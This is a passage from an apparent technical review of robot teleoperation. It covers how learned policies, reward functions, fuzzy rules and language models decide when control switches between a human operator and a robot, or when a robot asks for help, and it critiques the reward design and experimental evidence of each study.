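People also switched control manually during the trials on the real arm. The logs contain 18 switches by the network and four by people, and the manual ones all occurred in two of the ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether those two attempts succeeded. If both succeeded only because of the manual switches, TEAR would have succeeded without them in seven of the ten attempts.

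The live trials did not test a simple rule, such as letting the operator drive whenever the link is good. That rule might have succeeded about as often, but with the operator driving more. The link's condition was also easier to judge than a real one's, because in simulation TEAR received the exact settings of the software that degraded the link. *TEAR* lists congestion, and delays and losses that occur together, among the effects its tests left out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) describes a test on a live, congested network, but its system blends the two sets of commands with fixed weights instead of switching between them.

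### Two of the expert's seven handoffs

Zhang and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with the expert's handoffs in ten simulated attempts not used in training. The expert switched seven times. Based on the published rates, the network predicted six handoffs, two of which matched the expert's. The best hand-written rule they tried predicted 28, three of which matched. The network therefore produced far fewer false alarms than the rule but missed most of the expert's handoffs.

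The scoring was strict, since a prediction counted as correct only if it fell within five updates, or less than a tenth of a second, of the expert's switch. An operator who takes control half a second early may do just as well, which would help explain how TEAR could succeed nine times out of ten with a predictor that rarely agreed with the expert.

The expert's behaviour also explains some of the misses. In 20 real attempts, latency, jitter and packet loss all rose clearly in the two seconds before the expert handed control to the arm, but no camera cue showed a statistically significant change before the expert took control back. A fixed rule could probably decide when to give the arm control because the link is failing. The system would need to learn when the human should take over from an arm that is having difficulty, but the recorded signals give little indication of what prompted the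 expert to do so.

More demonstrations might help. The simulated arm's network trained on 30 attempts, which would contain only about 21 handoffs if they occurred as often as in the test set. The real arm used a separate network, trained on its own expert recordings, although the task was almost the same. Nobody tested whether the simulation-trained network would work on the real arm.

### Rewarding the robot for staying off the network

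In *Intelligent Mode-switching Framework for Teleoperation*, Kizilkaya, She and colleagues (2024) try to limit use of the communication link between an operator and a remote robot arm. The operator moves the arm to write the letter a, b, c or d. Once software has guessed the letter, the arm can finish it alone, and the operator's controller no longer has to send commands.

The policy that decides when to let the arm finish is a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. As a Markov decision process, the problem has these parts:

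- **State:** the estimated probability of each letter, how much of the movement the software has observed, and who is in control.
- **Actions:** stay in the present mode or switch.
- **Reward:** 1 for each time slot in which the arm works alone and 0 for each slot of teleoperation. At the end there is a bonus of up to 100, equal to the percentage of the letter that the arm wrote alone, if the estimated chance of completing the task is above a required level.

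Kizilkaya and colleagues recorded 600 letters written through the real arm and used them to train the policy and two prediction models. The first model predicts the letter and is right more than 90% of the time once the operator has written 60% of it. The second predicts the rest of the movement, with an error of about 11% for the second half of a letter and 5% for the last fifth. Waiting for the operator to write more improves both predictions but uses the link for longer.

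They define communication load as the average number of bits sent per time slot. Teleoperation uses 256 bits per slot, so if the operator writes the first 70% of a letter, the load is 0.7 × 256, or about 179. In their worked example, the policy switched at around that point, saving roughly 30%. The maximum reported saving, up to 50%, requires the arm to write half the letter.

In the worked example the policy also switched back and forth several times before it settled. Kizilkaya and colleagues say that the operator wouldn't notice, because the whole episode lasted less than half a second, but they didn't test this with operators. The reward doesn't discourage such switching. TEAR's designers prevented it with a gate, and Balazadeh and colleagues did so by penalizing every change of driver.

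TEAR observes the link at every update but has no penalty for using it. The letter-writing policy has a reward for leaving the link idle, but it can't react if the connection deteriorates halfway through a letter, because the state of the link is not among its inputs.

### Completion by formula

Kizilkaya and colleagues calculate the framework's completion rates with a formula. For teleoperation, they multiply the reliability of the link, which is almost 1, by an "operator experience coefficient" that they set at 0.85. For autonomous writing, they multiply the chance that the software predicts the letter correctly, or detects its mistake, by the chance that it predicts the movement correctly. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how much each mode is used.

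The assumed 0.85 largely determines whether autonomy looks helpful. Suppose autonomous writing succeeds 90% of the time and the arm is autonomous for 30% of the task:

| Operator's coefficient | Operator alone | Mixed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.865 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.935 |

Switching improves completion with the first operator and worsens it with the second. Kizilkaya and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient is subjective and say experiments could measure it for each operator.

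Averaging the two is also questionable. It would be right if each letter were written entirely in one mode. But when the operator writes the first part and the arm writes the rest, a mistake in either part can spoil the letter, so the chance of success could be lower than the average.

### What copying inherits

Some of the switching that a network copies may be unnecessary. In a simulation experiment by Chiou and colleagues, 16 operators who could switch freely did so 10.4 times per trial on average, with large differences between people. When only the expert-written rule could switch, it switched 3.1 times, and the same people finished slightly sooner (392 seconds against 418). They had also had more practice by then, which may explain the faster times. But operators who switched often in the first experiment still did so seven months later, when the rule could also switch, and frequent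 switchers performed no better than the others.

The labels also depend on the robot's controller, because the expert takes over where that controller tends to fail. If an engineer installs a better controller, a network trained on the old recordings will keep switching control to the operator where the arm no longer needs help.

Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, point out that people change how they drive when software begins to share control with them. The recordings therefore no longer describe how people drive once the copy is in use. For example, an operator who knows that TEAR will take over when the link fails might no longer slow down as the delay grows, and so reach states that never occurred in the expert's attempts.

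One remedy is to judge the timing of a handoff by what the expert does next. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to collect training data for robot arms. The robot requests a takeover when its internal readings differ from those in successful demonstrations by more than a set threshold. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the software lowers the threshold. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the request came too early, and the software raises it. Nobody has to label the right moment for a handoff. However, the threshold changes only after a takeover, so it stays the same when the robot fails without requesting one. Another remedy is offline reinforcement learning, which evaluates each recorded handoff by its results.

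### What a reward inherits

A policy learned from rewards depends on the reward values the designer chooses instead of on an expert's habits. In the letter-writing framework, the best policy also depends on how time is divided into slots. The 600 recordings contain 198,000 data points, or 330 per letter. If each data point is a time slot, an arm that successfully writes the last 30% of a letter alone earns 99 points for working alone and a bonus of 30, for a total of 129. An arm that writes the whole letter alone but misses the required level earns 330.

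Waiting until the 70% mark brings more reward than failing without help only if a letter has fewer than about 43 slots. The policy in the worked example waited, so its training probably used longer slots or something else that the published formula leaves out. Rewarding autonomous slots only after a successful letter would remove the problem at any slot length.

Oh and colleagues show that adding one term to the reward can make a large difference. In their simulation, software blends a user's commands with its own to move an arm to one of several objects. The basic reward is 10 for reaching the right object, −10 for hitting an obstacle and −2 for leaving the workspace. At every step, the extra term penalises the software for departing from the user's command where possible routes diverge, such as on either side of an obstacle. Elsewhere, it penalises departures from the robot's own plan for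 reaching the object the user wanted.

With the extra term, the success rate rose above 90% after 110 training attempts, but without it the rate fell during training. When a simulated user always steered straight at the object, collisions occurred in 2 of 15 attempts with the extra term, 9 with the basic reward and 7 with no assistance. The term works because it encodes the designers' view that a person should choose the route and a robot should follow it. All the users were programs that don't adapt to the assistance, so the experiments couldn't test Oh and colleagues' own warning about people who do adapt.

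Designers usually find such numbers by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose researchers described how they designed their rewards. All eight adjusted the rewards by hand until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A reward found this way can work in the situations the designer tries. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same reward may produce unwanted behaviour in a situation the designer never imagined. The paper suggests treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations, and having the robot act cautiously in situations that evidence does not cover.

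AI models can now do some of the work of adjusting the reward. *RDA* (2026) describes one that reads a written instruction, breaks the task into parts, proposes a reward and revises it based on how the trained robot fails. This could spare a designer many rounds of trial and error. But the person who needs the robot to write the letter "a" still has to decide how many spoiled letters to accept in exchange for halving the load on the network, because the instruction doesn't specify that.

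## A walking robot that learns when a request for help will be useful

The penalty a designer sets for asking for help reflects the value of the operator's time, but not whether the help will be useful. Jiang and colleagues tried to learn that from recordings. Their policy for an exploring robot learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in.

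### How much help is worth

Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren (2023), in *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents*, define the value of help as the expected cost of finishing a route without it, minus the expected cost with it. This value depends on more than how unsure a robot is of its position. In their example, a drone can make a single visit to one of two robots and tell it exactly where it is. Both robots are equally unsure of their positions, but one is about to pass close to an obstacle. If neither robot can sense the obstacle, the drone should visit the robot approaching it. If the robots can recognise the obstacle from the map, that robot can use the obstacle to correct its estimate of its position, so it needs the drone less.

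A drone that reports a position is also more dependable than a person. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each person could place one waypoint per tunnel, after which the session stopped and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next. Everyone saw the same robot make the same mistakes, so the only differences were when people stepped in and where they sent it.

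The robot explored significantly more ground after help from the five experienced or eleven intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from the eleven novices made no significant difference. The novices stepped in earliest and were about as confident as the experienced participants (7.0 out of 10 against 6.8), while the intermediates averaged 4.2. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

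Even expert operators don't always improve results much. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran teams of three or four real robots through twelve half-hour searches, half of them with an expert operator who could direct the robots. With an operator, the teams found 90 of 96 hidden objects, while the robots alone found 81, and they covered 11% more ground. But in one matched pair of missions, the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner.

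### Asking when a mistake cannot be undone

Earlier triggers depended only on the robot. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, based one on irreversible states, which a robot cannot leave without outside help. For example, an arm that knocks a peg off the table can't go on practising until someone picks the peg up. Their method, PAINT, trains a neural network to estimate whether the robot can still get back to its starting conditions. The robot calls a person when the estimate falls below 0.5.

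The network learns from labels that the person provides at each reset. Once the peg falls on the floor it stays there, so the person only has to find the step where it fell to label all earlier steps reversible and all later ones irreversible. They check the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. About 15 checks are enough for a recording of 25,000 steps.

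PAINT also discourages the robot from entering such states by treating them as if the robot would receive less than the worst ordinary reward at every step from then on. If the worst ordinary reward is 0, the penalty is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then an action that knocks the peg off the table has a Q-value of −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100.

In simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It still needed a thousand or more labels per task, and Xie and colleagues didn't test it on a real robot. They also warn that if a type of irreversible state first appears late in training, the network may misclassify it as reversible and delay the call for help. A robot driving in circles would never trigger a call, because it could always drive back to its starting point.

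Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, found that detecting irreversible states can be much easier than avoiding them. In one test, a simulated arm had to stop a cube already sliding towards the edge of a table. Given one recoverable state and one irreversible state, a trained network ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. But the arm couldn't reach round in front of the cube to block it. In the hardest version reported, the cube ended up out of reach in 95% of attempts, whether or not the network could override the arm's controller. Overrides based on perfect knowledge did no better.

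Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that the network should call a human in such cases. That seems right for a cube, which a person can put back on the table, but a call would be little use for a broken glass. PAINT's trigger doesn't distinguish between the two, because every call in its simulations brings a perfect reset.

### Asking when the policy is undecided

*Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion and Karaman, 2023) uses uncertainty instead. A robot navigates a building by camera, using a policy that the researchers trained beforehand and then left unchanged. A second, smaller network receives the visual features that the policy extracts, along with the direction and distance to the goal. It outputs the probabilities of going on alone and of asking a person to choose the next move.

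The closer the two probabilities are, the more uncertain the network counts as being. That uncertainty goes into the penalty for each request:

penalty = λ × (1 − |P(ask) − P(go on)|) × (share of actions taken by the human so far)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the human has taken 30% of the actions. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty for a request is 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the probability of asking is 0.95, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015. The paper describes a robot that asks when it is uncertain, but this formula penalizes those requests the most. It seems to train the network to be decisive about asking instead.

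The requests worked well in simulation all the same:

| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Trips completed | Actions taken by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 52% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 30% |
| 0 | 96% | 71% |

The expert in these trips was a program that always knew the shortest path, so its help was never bad. Igbinedion and Karaman then tried the λ = 0.5 approach with a real person in a simulated university basement that neither network had trained on. The robot completed 13 of 14 trips with the person taking 23% of the actions, and one trip without help. Almost any help could greatly improve the results of a robot that nearly always fails alone, and they didn't compare their policy with one that asked for help equally often but at random.

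In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou use a rule for requesting help that adapts as the robot learns. They report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over a method that requests help when the robot is uncertain.

### Three outputs, one decision

The training of Jiang and colleagues' policy directly accounts for the operator's likely effect. The network's input is a window of recent history, 100 time steps long in the training data. For each step, it includes the robot's speed, its change of position, the area explored and the time since the last alert. It also includes local costmaps, which are grids showing how hard or risky the nearby ground is to cross. The window therefore shows how long the robot has been stationary and can also show a gradual slowdown before it stops.

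A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries a summary forward, processes the numbers. A convolutional network, the kind used for images, processes the maps. The combined result feeds three outputs, called heads:

- The Q-head gives two Q-values, one for carrying on and one for asking.
- The autonomy head gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the robot would progress alone.
- The helpfulness head gives a score from 0 to 1 for the progress likely to follow an intervention.

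The robot uses only the Q-values to decide whether to ask for help. The other two heads are there to improve training. All three heads share internal features, and the network can predict progress well only if those features capture what makes progress likely. Learning this from rewards alone would be less direct.

The labels for these two heads come from the recordings. For autonomy, the researchers measured progress while the robot was exploring by itself, excluding periods when it was following someone's waypoint. For helpfulness, they measured how much new area the robot covered after an intervention. That label counts all later progress as the operator's, including progress that a robot about to free itself would have made anyway. Amuzig and colleagues' definition would subtract that progress. This network does not subtract it explicitly, so the Q-head has to learn the difference from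 the rewards.

### Learning without trying anything

The training was entirely offline, which creates a problem for Q-learning. Suppose the recordings include a long, clear tunnel where nobody intervened. The network still produces a Q-value for asking for help there, extrapolated from other places. If that guess is too high, the Q-learning update will select asking as the best next action, and the error will spread to earlier states. A robot that learned as it walked would try asking, get little from it and lower the value, but a robot trained only on recordings can't make that correction.

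Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training error. With two actions, the penalty in each recorded state is:

α × [ log( e^Q(carry on) + e^Q(ask) ) − Q(recorded action) ]

The logarithm is always slightly above the larger of the two Q-values, so the penalty is large when the action not taken has a much higher Q-value than the recorded one. Suppose the recorded action is to carry on, with a Q-value of 2, and asking has a Q-value of 5. The logarithm is 5.05 and the penalty is 3.05α. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the Q-value of asking and raising that of carrying on. If the Q-value of asking falls to 1 and the other stays at 2, the penalty is only 0.31α. If the recorded action had been to ask, the penalty with the original Q-values would have been 0.05α.

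Where the recordings contain requests that turned out well, the ordinary Q-learning error keeps the value of asking high. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy will not exceed its true value. Jiang and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 1.

"Conservative" here means staying close to what the recordings support, which does not necessarily protect the robot. If operators rarely stepped in on a certain kind of slope, the penalty discourages the robot from asking for help there, however dangerous the slope is. Balazadeh and colleagues' planner instead made optimistic assumptions about untested drivers, but it could then observe their driving.

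The pessimism can be excessive. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces it by using rewards from many consecutive recorded steps in each update, and gets better results on standard benchmarks than methods that use one step per update. Jiang and colleagues also use multi-step updates, but with a simpler formula.

The penalty also protects only against unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues point out that the finished policy may still encounter unfamiliar states. The policy here was moved from a simulated tracked robot in tunnels to a four-legged robot outdoors.

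### About a hundred waypoints

The training data came from 134 simulated episodes, based on the four tunnels that the 27 participants had seen. Cutting these episodes into windows produced more than 99,000 sequences, or about 740 per episode, so neighbouring sequences presumably overlap almost completely.

The human part of the data is smaller still. With one waypoint per person per tunnel, the participants can have placed at most 108. Jiang and colleagues extended this with simulated operators, using one model of novices and one of experts. They sorted the intermediate participants into these two groups by performance. Each model predicts where someone in its group would put a waypoint, given the robot's position, speed and surroundings. Each simulated operator also places waypoints at a characteristic distance from the robot, drawn from the distances people in that group had used.

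In the original recordings, participants received no alerts and decided for themselves when to step in, so they never ignored a request or answered a badly timed one. The paper doesn't explain how the training data came to include such cases. Every session also ended at the first waypoint, so no participant had to try again after a waypoint failed, and anything the policy learned about asking twice came from the simulated operators.

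### What the reward encourages

The reward depends on whether the robot asked, whether anyone helped, and whether the explored area then grew:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot carries on and explores new ground | +1 |
| The robot carries on and explores nothing new | −1 |
| It asks, someone helps, and the explored area grows | 1 + 10 × sigmoid(area gained) |
| It asks, someone helps, and nothing is gained | −1 |
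| It asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as x grows, so the smallest measurable gain earns about 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. If area is in square metres, a gain of 1 earns 8.3, a gain of 5 earns 10.9, and a gain of 50 earns 11. A good intervention therefore earns almost as much as an excellent one, and even a trivial one earns far more than a step of unaided progress.

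These rewards give the robot a strong incentive to ask for help, with no penalty for using the operator's time. Suppose a robot is exploring well and is certain to earn 1 on its next step. If the operator always answers, and a small gain follows with probability g, the expected immediate reward for asking is 6g − (1 − g) = 7g − 1. This is more than 1 whenever g is above 2/7 (about 0.29). A robot that is doing well will usually keep finding new ground after someone gives it a waypoint, so it would maximize its immediate reward by interrupting the operator constantly.

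The +1 for an unanswered alert is better justified. If the robot really was stuck, the alert was correct, and the policy shouldn't learn to stop sending alerts because the operator was busy. But the reward also means that a stuck robot that keeps alerting an absent operator earns as much per step as one that is exploring. In the doorway example, where each request carried a penalty, asking was worthwhile only if someone was likely enough to respond. Here a stuck robot should ask however unlikely a response is. If the available operator's help works less than 2/7 of the time and brings only small gains, the robot even earns more when it is ignored than when the operator responds.

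A reward closer to the value of assistance would subtract what the robot could have gained alone and a penalty for interrupting the human. If a robot would gain 4 square metres alone and 6 with help, the help adds only 2, but the published formula gives that request a reward of 10.98, almost the maximum.

The trained policy behaves much better than this arithmetic suggests it might. Jiang and colleagues plotted its alerts from the user study against the two predicted scores. The alerts clustered where predicted autonomy was low and, among those moments, were more frequent where predicted helpfulness was high. The conservative penalty may explain much of this. If the people in the recordings mostly left a robot alone when it was doing well, the penalty would have kept the value of asking low at such times, regardless of the reward.

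### Tests with simulated operators

Jiang and colleagues first compared policies on new simulated maps, using 50 runs with simulated novice operators and 50 with simulated experts. Besides the fixed thresholds, they tested the contextual bandit LinUCB and a score-based rule under which the robot requests help when predicted autonomy is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2. They also removed the extra heads from their own network to see what each contributed. They measured progress after an alert as the new area covered in the next ten seconds.

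| Policy | Area, experts (m²) | Area, novices (m²) | Progress after an alert, experts (m²) | Progress after an alert, novices (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199.0 | 189.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Score-based rule | 218.6 | 205.4 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Q-head only | 220.2 | 198.6 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Q-head and autonomy | 224.5 | 215.9 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| Q-head and helpfulness | 226.7 | 203.8 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
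| All three heads | 232.0 | 217.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

The full policy explored 17% more area than the thresholds with expert operators and 14% more with novices. It also sent far fewer alerts. Dividing the area explored by the reported progress per alert gives roughly 11 alerts per run instead of 24 with experts, and 13 instead of 40 with novices. The thresholds did especially badly with novices, probably because a poor waypoint leaves the robot stuck and triggers another alert.

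The lead over LinUCB is much smaller, at 3% and 5%, but statistically significant. It came from training the policy and the predictions together. Without the extra heads, the reinforcement learning policy explored slightly less than LinUCB, so planning ahead was not enough on its own to beat a method that considers one decision at a time. The score-based rule, which used both predictions without that policy, also did worse than the full policy.

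With novices, the autonomy head accounted for nearly all the extra area. If the help is unreliable, it makes sense that knowing when the robot can do without it matters most. The helpfulness head contributed more to the progress that followed each alert.

The tests used new maps, but the simulated operators were based on the same 27 people whose behaviour had shaped the training data. The simulated operators also answered every alert immediately. The tests are therefore better evidence of how well the method handles new places than of how well it handles new people.

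Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the help caused the progress that followed it. They picked 40 robot states at random and replayed each one twice, once with an intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), which is good evidence that the simulated help was useful on average. It would have been more informative to compare the gain from help in states where the robot requests it with the gain in states where it doesn't, because a good policy should produce requests where the gain is largest.

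### Twenty people and a Spot

The twenty people in the physical study, most of them novices, each supervised the Spot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts, one had threshold alerts and one had alerts from the learned policy, in random order. Throughout each session, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject each label, which kept them busy enough to miss things.

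| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to 14% more explored area than the thresholds and 19% more than no alerts, and both differences are clearly significant. Workload was also significantly lower with the learned policy than in either other condition. One participant was glad of the alerts while verifying objects, and others said the alerts reminded them to look back at the robot.

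There was no significant difference in recovery time, trust or the perceived usefulness of the alerts. Trust was slightly higher with the thresholds, which Jiang and colleagues suggest may be because people can easily see why a robot that has stopped is calling them.

The source of the additional area is less clear. The thresholds produced about eight successful interventions per session (47% of alerts) and the learned policy about seven (63%). The larger difference is in unsuccessful alerts, about nine per session against four. The learned policy may have alerted people when a waypoint was more useful, or it may have helped mainly by not prompting them to redirect a robot that was managing without them. Participants could presumably also step in without an alert, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

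The two predictions stayed surprisingly accurate outside the simulator, each with a typical error a little under 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average helpfulness was 0.65, and the network predicted 0.63. Repeating the recent average might have done almost as well if the scores change slowly, but Jiang and colleagues don't give that comparison.

The tests on the real robot also didn't include the score-based rule or LinUCB. LinUCB came close in simulation, so a simpler learned policy might have achieved much of the improvement over the thresholds.

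Jiang and colleagues list several limits of their study. Real operators delay or ignore alerts, but the simulation didn't model this. The physical study was small and covered one task in one environment. It had few experienced operators, so the evidence that the policy also suits experts comes from simulation. The logs also weren't detailed enough to compare kinds of failure, so it is unknown whether the policy was better at detecting a blocked passage than at detecting a robot going back and forth.

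The policy does not keep learning during use, so it can't discover that a particular operator is unusually good or unusually slow. Jiang and colleagues want to add learning during use and extend the method to several robots that compete for one person's attention. The reward would need to change for a team, because while the operator was busy freeing one robot, two other stuck robots would each earn +1 for every alert they sent.

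## Attempts to switch without task-specific data or rewards

Jiang and colleagues' alert policy depended on recorded human waypoints and a hand-written reward table. To avoid needing either, some researchers write the switching rule by hand or leave the choice to a language model. Others train the robot, before it meets its helper, to ask for help, or have it call a stronger AI model instead of a person. Most of these systems still rely on data and an objective elsewhere in their design.

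### A rule written by experts

Chiou and colleagues' Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS) is an expert-written rule with no reward function or trained network. A route planner, working from a map without unexpected obstacles or sensor noise, continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. EMICS subtracts the robot's actual speed from this figure to get the goal-directed motion error.

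Brief dips in speed are normal, so EMICS smooths the error:

E_t = 0.06 × e_t + 0.94 × E_{t−1}

Here e_t is the latest error and E_t is the smoothed error. If a robot that has been making perfect progress suddenly stops, the latest error jumps to its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, and the smoothed error passes 0.07 after 20 updates.

Three rules then decide whether to switch. They use fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large":

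- If the error is small or medium, leave control where it is.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave control where it is, because the driver is probably backing out of trouble.

The rules need no training, but their smoothing factor and the boundary of "large" come from the search described earlier, in which the researchers matched a simple threshold to operators' recorded handoffs. The fuzzy version also stays close to that threshold, which failed in the pilot. In Chiou and colleagues' published curves, "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second, barely above the old threshold of 0.07. The exception for reversing may therefore have helped more than the fuzzy logic.

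EMICS also has an objective, although nobody wrote it as a reward. It measures progress towards a chosen point, which makes getting there quickly the only goal.

In a simulated arena, sixteen people drove a robot to a marked point and back while sensor noise disrupted the autonomous navigation in one area and a puzzle distracted the operator in another. They averaged 374 seconds when both they and EMICS could switch autonomy levels. This was faster than when only one of them could, although practice may explain part of the gain over their earlier trials without EMICS. When both could switch, EMICS made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per trial, and for four people it made none.

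### Conflict for control

The mock disaster search in real offices was harder for EMICS, because operators had reasons to leave the planned route. Twelve people took part:

| Average per trial | Teleoperation only | Operator can switch | Operator and EMICS can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 366 | 328 | 350 |
| Switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

People were significantly faster when they could switch for themselves than when they could only teleoperate. Adding EMICS gave no further benefit. The average time was 22 seconds longer, though not significantly so.

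On average, EMICS made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and the operators made the other 11.7, which is 2.6 more than when only they could switch. An increase of about that size would be expected if operators took control back after most of EMICS's switches. Chiou and colleagues call this repeated overriding "conflict for control". When operators left the path to inspect a hazard sign, their goal had changed, but the planner was still measuring progress towards the middle of the room.

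EMICS waits a couple of seconds after each switch before it can switch again, but inspecting a sign takes longer than that. Each switch by EMICS also set off an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure alarm. Participants generally trusted EMICS but found it intrusive at times. Trials with more EMICS switches took longer (correlation 0.68), either because the conflicts slowed people down or because slow driving triggered more switches.

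### Adding the operator's attention and intentions

A rule could avoid some conflicts if it had information about the operator. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) adds two kinds of information. A neural network uses webcam images to estimate whether the operator is watching the screen, based on the angle of their head. A second program estimates which known point of interest the operator is driving towards, based on the robot's direction and its distance from each one.

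Their switcher, HierEMICS, puts four new rules ahead of the three in EMICS. The first rule that applies decides:

1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave it in control.
2. If the operator is looking away while teleoperating a moving robot, switch to autonomy.
3. If the operator is looking away while teleoperating and is not exploring a point of interest, switch to autonomy.
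4. If the operator is teleoperating and exploring a point of interest, leave them in control.

Thirteen people searched a simulated disaster site once with each switcher:

| Average per trial | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
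| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time (s) | 283 | 272 |

Every difference except time is statistically significant. The paper gives p = 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant, but this is almost certainly a typing error, because the test statistic (Z = −2.266) corresponds to a p of about 0.023. Ten people had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. Participants blamed the conflicts for most of their collisions, which makes sense if the software kept taking over while they steered through tight spaces.

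The test suited HierEMICS because the operators had to explore known points of interest, the task that gives EMICS the most trouble. The fourth rule works only if someone has listed those points in advance. An operator who stops to look at something that isn't on the list would probably still lose control. HierEMICS therefore replaces some of the missing task data with knowledge of the site. Experts also ranked the rules by how serious a mistake would be, which sets the kind of priorities a reward function would express in numbers.

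### A language model that changes what the joystick does

Language models learn a lot about everyday tasks from text, so they might supply knowledge that a designer would otherwise have to write down for each task. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LAMS* on a robot arm controlled with a joystick. The arm can move in three directions, rotate in three ways, and open or close its gripper. The joystick moves only up, down, left and right, so each push has to do different things at different times. Pushing up, for example, can move the arm forward, raise it, tilt it up or open the gripper.

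A control mode determines what each of the four joystick pushes does. LAMS uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the mode. The operator controls the robot throughout, and LAMS changes only what the joystick does. LAMS doesn't learn when to switch modes. It queries GPT-4o for a new mode at the start of the task and whenever the operator pauses for 1.5 seconds.

The prompt describes in words where each object is relative to the gripper. GPT-4o gives a probability for each possible meaning of each push, and LAMS normally takes the most likely one. If the operator has just made that movement, LAMS instead takes the second most likely, provided its probability is above 0.2. The operator can correct any choice with a button. A second language model turns these corrections into general rules (for example, pouring may require the arm to roll), which LAMS adds to the prompt.

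Ten people poured water into a bowl and put a book on a shelf, three times each with every method. The table gives the average number of manual mode changes on the third attempt. The figures for the other methods follow from the percentage reductions that Tao and colleagues report.

| Method | Pouring water | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed modes, all changes by hand | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| Rules written for each task | 7.8 | 7.0 |
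| GPT-4o without corrections | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| LAMS | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Without corrections, GPT-4o did about as well as rules that a designer had written for each task, which saves effort. The rest of the improvement came from the operators' corrections. On their first attempts with LAMS, people still needed 7.5 and 6.3 manual changes. The corrections are task-specific data, which LAMS collects during use instead of beforehand. Between tasks, the researchers cleared the rules learned from these corrections, so the operator had to start correcting again.

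LAMS was weakest at rotations. It offered the right movement 80% of the time when the operator needed to tilt the arm up or down, but only 40% for turning it left or right and 50% for rolling it. Tao and colleagues did not analyse completion times, so it is unclear whether fewer corrections saved more time than the pauses took.

### A language model as the only switch

Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, gave language models more responsibility. Operators wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to three simulated robots, each controlled by its own copy of GPT-4. The researchers first tried to make the model answer in a fixed vocabulary of robot actions, but its answers sometimes fell outside that vocabulary. They then used function calling, which lets a model choose from actions the programmer has defined.

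Twelve people tried the system. Many had fixed ideas about how to talk to a robot and seldom explored what it could understand. Those who did explore had much more natural conversations with it. An operator who gives only basic commands benefits little from a language model that could, for instance, discuss how much a robot should do alone.

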